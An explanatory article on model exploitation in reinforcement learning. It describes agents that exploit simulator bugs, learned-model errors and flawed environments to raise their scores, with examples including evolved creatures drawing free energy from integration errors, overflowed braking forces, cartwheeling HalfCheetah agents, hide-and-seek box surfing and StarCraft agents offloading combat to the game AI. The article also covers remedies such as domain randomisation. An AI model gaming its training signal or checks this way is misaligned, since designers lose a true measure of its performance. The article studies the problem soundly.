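# Agents exploiting flaws in simulators and errors in learned world models

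## Simulators, world models and what it means to exploit one

Model exploitation is a failure in which an agent that learns or plans inside a simulator finds behaviour that earns a high score only because the simulator is inaccurate. The same behaviour loses that high score in the real environment. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. It occurs in hand-written physics simulators and in neural networks trained on data to predict what happens next.

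People train agents in simulators mainly because learning can take more trials than are practical in the real world. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) pointed out in *PILCO* that even the mountain car, a toy problem about getting an underpowered car up a hill, often takes tens of trials to learn and sometimes thousands. A low-cost robot may wear out before it completes that many. In evolutionary robotics, where a program breeds robot controllers by selection over many generations, one experiment can require millions of test runs. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017) observed in *20 Years of Reality Gap* that after two decades most of that field's experiments still took place in simulation.

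### A robot in a maze

Suppose a robot has to find its way out of a maze of 100 squares. Its *state* is the square it stands on. At each step it takes an *action*, which is a move north, south, east or west. The *transition* is the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. Here, the robot moves to the neighbouring square unless a wall blocks it, in which case it stays where it is. Where chance plays a part, the transition is a probability distribution over next states, written T(s′ | s, a). After each action the robot receives a *reward* of 1 if it reached the exit and 0 otherwise.

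A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Running the policy produces a *rollout*, a sequence of states and actions, and the *return* of the rollout is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that gets out on its fourth move has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729, and one that gets out on its twelfth has 0.9¹¹ = 0.314, so training favours short routes. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the *effective horizon*. It roughly measures how far ahead rewards still matter to the choice of policy, and is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

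The robot starts training with a policy that moves it more or less at random. It runs some rollouts and computes their returns. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make the actions in the better rollouts more likely, and the process repeats with the adjusted policy. Training only requires an environment that takes a state and an action and gives back the next state and a reward. That environment can be a real maze or a computer program.

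The only open route to the exit takes twelve moves. A straight line would take four, but a wall blocks it. Because of a flaw in the simulator, a move east from one square passes through this wall. Early in training, some rollouts take this shortcut by chance. They return up to 0.729, while the best rollout along the open route returns 0.314, so training reinforces the shortcut and the finished policy heads straight for the wall. In the real maze, the robot hits the wall and stays on the same square. Since the state hasn't changed, the policy keeps picking the same action and the robot stays stuck.

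| Policy | Return in the simulator | Return in the real maze |
|---|---|---|
| Four moves, through the wall | 0.729 | 0 |
| Twelve moves, by the corridor | 0.314 | 0.314 |

The reward in this example is correct, because the designer wanted the robot out of the maze and rewarded it for getting out. The learning algorithm also worked correctly, since it found the policy with the highest return available to it. A single wrong transition caused the wrong behaviour by reversing the ranking of the two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition of exploitation on this kind of reversal.

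### Kinds of simulator

The oldest kind is the physics engine, a hand-written program that computes motion from masses, joints, contacts and friction. An engine goes wrong where its programmers simplified or left out something, such as air resistance, or where the numerical method becomes unstable. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, who worked with the engines ODE, Bullet and Dart, report that simulated robots commonly "explode", breaking their own joints, because this makes the main body travel at high speed.

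A learned dynamics model replaces a simulator's hand-written rules with a function fitted to recorded transitions. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard method, in which a neural network f̂ predicts the next state from the current state and action. Training minimises the average of ‖sₜ₊₁ − f̂(sₜ, aₜ)‖², the squared distance between the recorded and predicted next states. Such a model can let an agent pass through a wall even if nobody programmed that flaw. If no recorded move ran into the wall, the network predicts the result from moves it has data on, perhaps moves across open floor. Deisenroth and Rasmussen warned that once a long prediction leaves the training data, an ordinary fitted function gives essentially arbitrary answers with full confidence.

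"World model" is a looser term. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), found that specialists often mean a learned transition function and a reward predictor, while other researchers mean a general-purpose simulator that can support many kinds of what-if reasoning. An agent can exploit even a world model in the narrow sense. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized the idea in deep learning with a network that compressed each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers and predicted the next list. They trained a policy entirely inside these predictions and then moved it to the real game.

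Video world models work on a larger scale and generate the frames themselves. Zidan and colleagues include Google DeepMind's Genie, NVIDIA's Cosmos and OpenAI's Sora in this group, though whether Sora is a genuine world model is disputed. In a video model of the maze, the wall might fade between frames. A language model can also serve as a simulator if it is given a description of a situation and an action and writes what happens next, such as a software tool's output or a customer's reply. Its typical error is to write a plausible continuation that would not have happened.

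### Training, planning and the supply of data

The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two ways an agent can use any of these simulators. One is to train a policy on simulated rollouts, as the maze robot did. Doing this with a learned model goes back at least to Dyna, Richard Sutton's 1991 architecture. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses "Dyna" for the general idea of training a learner on synthetic data from a model. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) is an influential later example.

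The alternative is to plan at decision time. The agent tries out candidate action sequences in the simulator, carries out the first action of the best one, observes the actual result, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Frequent replanning limits how far a plan can drift from reality. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared the return that the model predicted with the return the agent obtained on a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten episodes each, and found small differences. The paper says this is probably because its planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

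Replanning wouldn't help the maze robot, though. After each bump, it is still on the same square with the same simulator, so it plans to go east again. Replanning can correct errors that build up along the way, but here the simulator is wrong about the same spot every time the robot plans.

A flaw in a simulator remains until someone changes the simulator, whereas correcting an error in a learned model depends on whether new data arrive. In *online* learning, the agent keeps returning to the real environment. In the basic loop that Kurutach and colleagues describe, the agent collects real transitions with its current policy, refits the model on all the data so far, improves the policy inside the model until the predicted return stops rising, and then starts over. The maze robot's first crash would be recorded as a move east that left the robot where it was, and the next model would probably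 have a solid wall there. The robot has to crash in the real maze to correct each hole, and the new policy may find another hole elsewhere.

*Offline* reinforcement learning allows no such correction. The agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as the logs of an older controller, and has no further contact with the environment. If the older controller never went near the wall, the logs contain no data about it. But a new policy visits different states from those in the logs, a change known as *distribution shift*, and the model has to make predictions for those states too. Faults in a physics engine also go uncorrected unless an engineer notices them and edits the code.

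### Exploitation and its neighbours

*RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing world models, defines exploitation roughly as when a policy optimising inside an imperfect model discovers transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to reach artificially high returns that do not transfer to the true environment. Exploitation therefore requires an error in the transitions, a search that finds it, and a gain that does not transfer. Several better-known problems meet only some of these conditions.

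*Reward hacking* can occur even when the simulator's transitions are correct. Suppose the maze simulator's walls are perfect, but the designer tries to speed up learning by giving an extra reward of 0.5 whenever the robot enters the square halfway along the corridor. A robot that steps on and off that square forever has a return of about 1.55, against 0.61 for one that crosses it once and leaves. It would behave the same way and get the same return in the real maze, because the fault is in the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real example from the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where an agent given a bonus for hitting green blocks kept circling round the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

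Krakovna and colleagues instead count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification, so they treat exploiting a simulator bug as another case of specification gaming. This view has some merit, because in both cases the search has found an assumption that the designer got wrong, often without knowing they had made it. But the repairs differ, since closing the hole in the wall requires fixing the simulator, while stopping the robot from shuttling over the bonus square requires changing the reward.

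*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that for every exploitable pair of transition models, there is a second reward function that produces a case of reward hacking in the original environment, but that the converse is false. For example, if the robot is rewarded for choosing "east" wherever it is, the returns of the policies "always east" and "always west" do not depend on where the walls are. Errors about walls then cannot be exploited, but the reward can still be the wrong one.

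Ordinary *prediction error* does not involve the search that exploitation does. A maze of 100 squares with four moves from each has 400 transitions, and the faulty simulator gets 399 of them right, so by the usual measure it is 99.75% accurate. If the hole had been in a dead end far from the exit, the accuracy would have been the same, but the robot would have lost nothing. Errors in the other direction also do less harm. A false wall in the simulator may hide a short cut, but a policy that takes the longer route will get the same return as in training.

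Kurutach and colleagues agree that exploitation is a form of overfitting, but argue that standard cures such as regularisation and testing on held-out data are not sufficient. Those methods help a model predict new cases from the same distribution as its training data. Policy optimisation shifts that distribution towards regions where data are scarce and the model's errors make the policy look better than it is. I would give this argument more weight than any accuracy figure, because average accuracy on past data doesn't show which errors policy optimisation will find.

 

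The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance when a policy moves from simulation to the real environment, whatever the cause. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quotes an earlier warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks that programs that work on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors behave differently. A maze robot that takes the intended route can still get lost if a wheel slips and a right-angled turn comes out at 80 degrees. This is a sim-to-real gap without exploitation, because the policy gained nothing from the simulator's lack of wheel slip.

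The sim-to-real gap and model exploitation often occur together, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* seems too quick to treat them as the same failure. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis tested controllers evolved in simulation on a real four-legged robot. The best controller's real score differed from its simulated score by more than 100%. When they used a predictor fitted to a few real tests to steer evolution towards behaviours it predicted would transfer, the difference for high-performing controllers fell below 10%. The physics engine was surprisingly accurate for some behaviours, but the unrestricted search had settled on others for which it was less accurate.

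Comparing predicted with actual returns, as *Dream-MPC* does, is a useful but limited check. A large shortfall in actual returns could come from exploitation or from slipping wheels. Reward hacking produces no shortfall, so the check can't detect it.

### How the term arose

Researchers worried about model exploitation before it had that name. Roboticists spoke of the reality gap, while researchers who learned their models from data spoke of "model bias", which Deisenroth and Rasmussen explained in 2011 as the built-in assumption that the learned model resembles the real environment closely enough. They cited three papers from 1997, including Schneider's *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, which describes a planner that crashed a simulated cart and pole on longer journeys because the best path in its model strayed far from the data. (In that title,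 "exploiting" means the designer making good use of uncertainty estimates.) The term "model bias" describes a fault in the model but not the search that finds it. In 2018, Kurutach and colleagues wrote of policies that "exploit" regions with too little data, and Ha and Schmidhuber titled a section "Cheating the World Model" after their agent learned to move so that the monsters in its simulated game never fired. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* dates the phrase "model exploitation" to the period after Ha and Schmidhuber's paper and *When to Trust Your Model*. In 2021, a review of robot learning, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, called model exploitation a well-known challenge.

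## How agents exploit bugs in physics engines

A physics engine simulates motion in short increments. The length of each increment is the *time step*, written dt, and is often a hundredth of a second or less. The engine stores the position and velocity of every body. At each step, it adds up the forces acting on each body, such as gravity, friction and the torque of the agent's motors. It uses the total force and the body's mass to calculate acceleration, then uses the acceleration to update velocity and position. Finally, it checks whether any bodies overlap and pushes apart those that do.

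Several things can go wrong in this cycle. The arithmetic that moves a body forward one step can create energy from nothing. The overlap check can miss a collision. A number can grow too large for its allotted memory. The programmer may also have forgotten to include a rule that is obvious in the real world. Agents have exploited all of these faults, and the best-known early cases are more than thirty years old.

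### Energy from the time step

The simplest way to take a step is the explicit Euler method. It treats a body's velocity v and acceleration a as constant for the whole step, so that the new position and velocity are

x_new = x + v·dt
v_new = v + a·dt

In reality both change during the step, and the method overshoots slightly. For a back-and-forth motion the size of the error has an exact formula. Take a unit mass on a frictionless spring, with acceleration a = −ω²x. The number ω, in radians per second, sets how fast the mass swings. Its energy is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), which should never change. Putting one Euler step into this expression gives

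E_new = ½[(v − ω²x·dt)² + ω²(x + v·dt)²]

When the squares are multiplied out, the terms containing x·v cancel, and what remains is

E_new = E · (1 + (ω·dt)²)

The energy therefore grows at every step, wherever the mass is. With dt = 0.01 seconds, there are 100 steps in a second. A slow swing of 2 rad/s multiplies the energy by 1.0004 at each step, or about 4% growth over the second. A swing of 20 rad/s multiplies it by 1.04 at each step, and 1.04¹⁰⁰ is about 50. A shorter time step reduces the error but requires more computation. The table gives the energy after one simulated second as a multiple of the starting energy.

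| Motion | dt = 0.01 s | dt = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s (one swing in about three seconds) | 1.04 | 1.004 |
| 20 rad/s (about three swings a second) | 50 | 1.5 |

A programmer who tests such an engine on slow movements will see nothing wrong with it. Karl Sims ran into the errors that fast movements cause while evolving virtual creatures, a project described in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994). The creatures' bodies were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks, which evolved together with the bodies, set the torque at each joint. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who use evolutionary search, reports that when Sims selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. The simulator at first used a simple Euler method, and the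 integration errors added up to free energy that drove these creatures through the water at unrealistic speeds.

The figures in the table don't carry over to Sims's simulator, because a swimmer's limb is not a frictionless spring and water drags on it. But the formula does suggest why twitching worked. The gain per step rises with the square of the frequency, and small parts are easiest to shake fast. Sims concluded that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit any bug of this kind.

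This particular energy error is easy to fix. If the engine updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to move the body, the spring's energy oscillates around a fixed value instead of growing, as long as ω·dt stays below 2. Many engines now do this.

### Bodies that overlap

A simple engine checks for collisions only at the end of each time step. If a step lasts a hundredth of a second, a foot coming down at 1 metre per second can be a centimetre inside the floor before the engine detects contact. Engines commonly respond by pushing the foot out with a force proportional to its depth, as a compressed spring would. A real spring returns only the energy that went into compressing it, but nothing resisted the foot on its way in, so the push adds up to ½kd² of new energy, where k is the stiffness of the simulated spring and d is the depth. Depth grows in proportion to the time step,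 so a step ten times as long can add a hundred times as much energy.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells in a simulator that chose its own time step to save computation. According to Lehman and colleagues, the simulator treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them a shorter time step. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which the simulator ran with a long, coarse time step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between checks, the engine pushed them back up, and the resulting vibration moved the robots quickly across the floor. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size, and changing the rule for the time step. The exploit depended more on the rule tying the time step to body size than on the coarse step itself, because that rule let the search control a numerical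 setting.

Sims's creatures had found collision bugs too. When Sims selected for jumping, some evolved to knock the corners of two of their own body parts together, triggering an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. In other runs, they grew paddles and moved by hitting themselves, which worked because of a bug in how the simulator conserved momentum. A real body can't move this way because the forces between its own parts cancel out.

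### Numbers too large to store

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve control software for the gear that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The plane's hook catches a cable that runs to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking force on the drums from moment to moment. A good solution stops the plane without putting too much force on the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but evolution almost immediately produced programs with near-perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

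Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. Every stored number has a largest possible value, and some kinds start again from zero when a calculation exceeds it, like the mileage counter of an old car. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved controllers braked so violently that the computed force rolled over in this way. The simulator recorded no stress at all, so a controller that would have torn the aircraft apart got the top score.

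A different sort of overflow appeared two decades later in HalfCheetah, a standard reinforcement learning test in which a flat, two-legged figure earns reward for moving to the right as fast as it can. The test runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine many researchers in the field use. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) used an automatic procedure to tune PETS, an agent that fits several neural networks to recorded transitions and plans its actions with them. The procedure tuned settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps the agent plans ahead. It trained a population of agents side by side and at intervals replaced the worst with altered copies of the best.

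Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared tuning methods in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*. When they tuned the planner's settings, the five best agents in a population learned to cartwheel and scored around 50,000, while most agents under the other methods learned to run and scored around 10,000. The paper explains that an agent can turn a stumble into a flip and the flip into a cartwheel, and that a chain of cartwheels builds up far more speed than running. Eventually the agents moved too fast for MuJoCo to simulate stably. About 40 seconds into a simulated run, it logged an infinite or huge acceleration and a warning that the simulation was unstable.

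It is hard to say exactly where the physics went wrong, because a cartwheel is a possible movement and no real half-cheetah exists to compare it with. But Zhang and colleagues also describe a bug that lets the forward speed rise without limit, which is impossible for any real body. Lambert and colleagues take the result as proof that existing algorithms can perform much better than they had so far. They also observe that the field had come to use MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left its progress open to gaming. The second observation seems more important, because a fivefold gain that ends in a numerical error is weak evidence of how well the agent can run.

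PETS plans inside a learned model, but it exploited a flaw in the physics engine that the model was trained to imitate. On this task, the settings for training the model mattered more than the planner's settings. A model that imitates the engine more accurately will also reproduce its flaws.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

Sometimes a physics engine calculates correctly but omits a law of nature. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the football-shaped buckyball. An evolutionary search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested formula for the forces between carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms in the same place. The formula didn't rule this out, presumably because nobody had ever applied it to such a case. The physicists added a rule against it, but ended the collaboration after the next search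 found other very low-energy arrangements that broke a different physical law.

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment contains some of the most elaborate examples. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes how two teams of agents trained against each other in MuJoCo, among walls, ramps and boxes that they could grab or lock in place. The hiders received a reward of 1 at each time step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

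After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million games, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers had not expected any new strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. Riding a box was possible because the agents' movement action applied a force to their own bodies even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box along with itself. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built anything, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time.

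*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, calls this "box surfing" a bug in the physics simulator. That seems slightly off, because MuJoCo computed the right motion for the forces it was given. The fault lay with the environment, which let agents push themselves along without anything to push against. Another trick from the same experiment did exploit a failure of collision handling. The hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, it would go through the wall and be permanently out of the seekers' reach.

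An early version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek game had no boundary, and the hiders always won by picking up a wall and running backwards behind it forever. The designers then enclosed the space and penalized agents for leaving it. OpenAI later wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies the agents found.

### Game engines

A game engine's physics, scoring, level changes and computer-controlled opponents may all contain bugs. In NERO, a 2005 video game, players train robots that evolve while the game runs, and place walls to teach them to get around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls and over the top. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial engine the game was built on. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls instead.

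The Atari game Q\*bert had a bug that went unnoticed through decades of human play. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to find policies for the game, and one policy used a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the second. The platforms began to blink, and the agent collected points until the episode ended. Lehman and colleagues report that this raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had written a different version, did not know of the bug. The case shows how long a bug can go unnoticed, but it is not model exploitation in the strict sense, because Q\*bert does not stand in for a real environment where the gain could fail to transfer. The agent would earn the same points on any copy of the game with the same bug.

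In the strategy game StarCraft II, the flaw was in the connection between the game and the researchers' training program. Each agent controlled one unit in a small battle. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that the rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan. Then they saw that the agents were moving their units outside the area where the training program controlled them. There, the game's own computer player, which was quite competent, took over the units and did the fighting. The researchers changed the boundary so that the computer player could no longer take control.

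### A language model and a solar simulator

Evolved creatures and game agents start from more or less random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about the physical world. It can still produce impossible designs. *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes one such case in detail.

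A language model wrote a program that arranged triangular solar panels in three dimensions to catch more light in the morning and evening than a flat panel does. A simulator computed how much energy the arrangement would collect on 21 June in Boston, and the model then wrote modified versions of the program to improve that score. For every six minutes of daylight, the simulator drew a line from the centre of each small patch of panel towards the sun and checked whether another panel blocked it.

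The first search found designs about four times as good as a flat panel. Their upper panels floated about ten metres up, attached to nothing, which let light in underneath. The simulator modelled the optics correctly but did not check whether anything held the panels up. The researchers' coding agent, Google's Antigravity, identified the problem and proposed a test that starts from the panels touching the ground, follows shared corners from panel to panel, and heavily penalises any structure with panels it cannot reach.

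The next search found a fault in the simulated optics. It produced slivers of panel less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels separated by gaps too small for the program's arithmetic to register the solid surface in between. Light therefore passed through a panel without a shadow forming, and the panels below collected it again. After the researchers patched this too, the search found designs that obeyed the rules. The best one collected 2.9% more energy than the best human design they tested, an open cube with the same panel area.

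Brenner and colleagues call the impossible designs reward hacking, although they did want energy yield and the errors were in the program that computed it. Antigravity had already reviewed the original simulator and found several small mistakes, including one in the calculation of reflected light, but correcting them did not prevent either exploit.

Dharna and colleagues argue more generally that the broad knowledge of such models does not stop them from exploiting flaws and can make them better at it. The solar panel example supports at least the first part of that claim. A system built on a language model could recognise a floating panel as impossible when it was used to look for violations, but the search selected designs only by their score.

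### Why testing misses what search finds

All these bugs were rare in ordinary use, and some of the programs had worked well for years. Suppose one random rollout in a million triggers a bug. A programmer who watches a few hundred test runs will almost certainly never see it, but a search that tries ten million rollouts has only about one chance in 22,000 of missing it. If the bug raises the score, an evolutionary search also copies the candidates that trigger it. If each of these leaves two offspring per generation that also trigger the bug, one candidate becomes more than a thousand in ten generations. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes the actions that trigger the bug more likely.

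Designers can't tell from a rising score that an agent is exploiting a bug, because a successful exploit also raises the score. Foerster's team discovered the exploit by looking at the behaviour. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good and came too soon. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise anyone who trains in simulation to watch the solutions regularly, though this works better for spotting a robot that climbs walls than a sliver of solar panel thinner than a millimetre.

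Odd behaviour does not always indicate a bug. In one experiment, researchers searched for walking styles for a six-legged robot and included the case in which no foot ever touches the ground, which they thought impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues count this as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues place a similar case, a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips, among the exploits of environmental weaknesses, although the researchers had deliberately removed the rule that normally ends a run when the robot falls. Neither robot seems to have benefited from incorrect physics, so both are better described as valid solutions.

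### What the anecdotes leave open

The two collections cannot show how often agents exploit simulator bugs, because they don't count the runs in which no exploit occurred. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a "greatest hits". Dharna and colleagues chose 26. Published experiments, by contrast, underreport exploits. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, run the experiment again and report only the final version, so many exploits are never published.

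Results on HalfCheetah suggest that a single rate might not mean much anyway, because changing the search can remove an exploit even when the task and engine stay the same. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version of their tuning procedure that went back to earlier, better agents whenever performance had dropped. When this version tuned the planner's settings, its agents learned to run but never to cartwheel, because an agent has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and the procedure kept replacing the ones that fell.

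"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" (2018) describes a benefit of these exploits, which it calls unintended debugging. An exploit reveals a fault that would otherwise have stayed in the simulator and might have spoiled other work. Feldt's aircraft brake led to early research on using evolutionary search to test software, which helped to found a new field. The solar panel search led to a better simulator as well as better panels.

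However, using search to debug a simulator exposes errors that raise the score and misses those that lower it, so a simulator can be patched many times and still be wrong about good designs that the search has abandoned. The physicists in the carbon-atom example gave up after two rounds of patching. Patching also requires a specific fault to fix, and there isn't one when a simulated motor is slightly too strong at every speed.

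## Randomising and correcting a physics simulator

Suppose every motor in a simulated robot delivers 5% more torque than the real motor. The code has no bugs, and the simulated robot walks much as the real one does. But a policy trained to jump as high as possible may learn to rely on the extra torque when it lands, so that the real robot's knees give way.

Every physics engine contains approximations like this. One number usually represents the friction between a foot and the floor, although real friction varies from spot to spot. A simulated motor may respond at once or after a fixed delay, while a real motor's delay varies. Contact is especially sensitive. Many engines treat surfaces as slightly soft, so a standing robot's feet sink a little into the simulated floor. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Contact-UAN* that raising their humanoid by 2 millimetres in MuJoCo roughly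 halved the upward force from the ground.

Training fits a policy to these numbers as readily as to facts about the robot, since either can raise the return. Engineers can vary the uncertain numbers during training so that a policy cannot depend on any one value, or they can measure the real robot and correct the simulator.

### Too little noise and too much

In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues tried adding random variation to a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They built the simulator from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, then used it to evolve small neural networks that would avoid obstacles or drive towards a lamp. Some runs had no noise in the simulated sensors and motors, some had the amount measured on the robot, and some had double that amount. They then loaded the networks onto the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely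 its behaviour matched the simulation.

| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In a simulator without noise, one network evolved to circle the room by always turning exactly ninety degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it couldn't settle into the circuit. Because the network was blind on one side, the robot ran into things.

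Too much simulated noise made a different exploit possible. One light-seeking network used a sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were too dimly lit to turn the wheels together. In the simulator, the doubled noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold and drove the robot forwards. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

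The averages are rough because the researchers scored by eye and each average comes from five networks. The two failures are more informative because they show that a simulator's noise can also be wrong, and that evolution exploited it both when there was too little and when there was too much.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, defined this kind of overfitting statistically and called it *simulation optimisation bias*. The policy that performs best on a finite sample of simulated worlds tends to perform better on that sample than it would across the full distribution the sample came from.

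Suppose a robot must cross floors that are equally likely to be slippery or grippy. Sprinting scores 10 on grippy floors and 0 on slippery ones, and skating scores the reverse. A careful walk scores 8 on both, so it is the best policy overall, while the other two average 5. If the designer trains the robot in a single simulated world, either sprinting or skating scores highest, with 10. With two randomly drawn worlds, both have the same floor half the time, and sprinting or skating again scores highest. With four, all have the same floor only one time in eight, and otherwise the careful walk scores highest.

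| Worlds in the sample | Winner's average score in the sample | Winner's average score on all floors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 8.25 | 7.6 |

In general, let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π in a world with physical parameters ξ, and let Ĵₙ(π) be its average over n sampled worlds. Then

E[max over π of Ĵₙ(π)] ≥ max over π of E[J(π, ξ)]

The truly best policy is a candidate in every sample, so the highest score in a sample is at least that policy's score there, which averages to the right-hand side. The difference between the two sides is the bias. Muratore and colleagues use the same name for a closely related quantity, the shortfall of a trained policy from the best possible one, and use the optimistic left-hand side to bound it from above. They also prove that their estimate of the shortfall does not grow, on average, as the number of worlds increases.

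Their algorithm, SPOTA, uses this estimate to decide when to stop training. It trains a candidate policy on a batch of sampled worlds, then trains copies of the candidate further on fresh batches. If the copies do much better than the candidate on those batches, SPOTA trains a new candidate on a larger sample. It stops when an upper confidence limit on the difference falls below a chosen threshold.

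In a simulated task where a robot arm balances a ball on a plate, the resulting policy kept its performance over a wider range of friction values and delays than one trained in a single world. It also lost less performance when the researchers moved it to a different physics engine. The confidence limit applies only to worlds drawn from the training distribution, so it did not cover that move and would not cover a move to the real world.

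### Domain randomisation

Training one policy in many versions of a simulator is called *domain randomisation*. The designer chooses which parameters to vary, such as masses, friction and delays, and gives each a range. At the start of every episode, the program draws a new value for each parameter and usually holds it fixed until the episode ends. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all the draws. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots, writes the objective as

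max over π of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where p(ξ) is the distribution that the designer chose. Some methods train for the worst draws instead of the average.

Averaging rewards over randomised physics parameters makes an exploit less rewarding if it works only in a narrow range of values. Suppose a strange gait scores 15 when the friction coefficient is between 0.79 and 0.81 but only 2 elsewhere, while an ordinary walk scores 10 at any value. With friction fixed at 0.80, training favours the strange gait. If the simulator instead draws friction uniformly from 0.4 to 1.2 for each episode, only 2.5% of episodes fall in the narrow range. The strange gait then averages 0.025 × 15 + 0.975 × 2, or about 2.3, so training favours the walk.

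Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 simulator parameters over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each part of the arm could be anything from a quarter to four times its normal value. The sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The policy also had a memory, which let it infer how its current environment behaved from its recent actions and their results.

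| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomised, without memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomised, without memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |

The policies that scored 67% and 0% differed only in their training, so comparing them gives the fairest measure of what randomisation achieved. The policy with memory still worked when a packet of crisps was stuck to the bottom of the puck.

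Peng and colleagues then retrained it with some of the variation removed. Real-world success fell to 25% without sensor noise, 29% with a fixed time between actions, 48% with fixed puck friction and 64% with fixed masses. Timing and sensing errors mattered most, though these trials were also small. *SwingBot* (2026), on a humanoid that swings from bar to bar, varies mass over a much narrower range, at most 15% either way, but still varies the delay before an action by up to five control steps.

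Some tasks don't need randomised physics. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) describes policies for a four-legged robot that transferred to the real machine without it. In simulation, these policies tolerated larger modelling errors than earlier work had used for randomisation. Theory offers little help in deciding when randomisation is needed. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known limits on the sim-to-real gap under randomisation assume a finite set of actions, whereas most robot controllers choose from a continuous range.

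### Errors present in every draw

Randomisation does not remove an exploit if every randomised version of the simulator contains the error behind it. In the maze with a hole in the wall, varying the friction of the robot's wheels would not have closed the hole. A designer can vary only the parameters that the simulator has.

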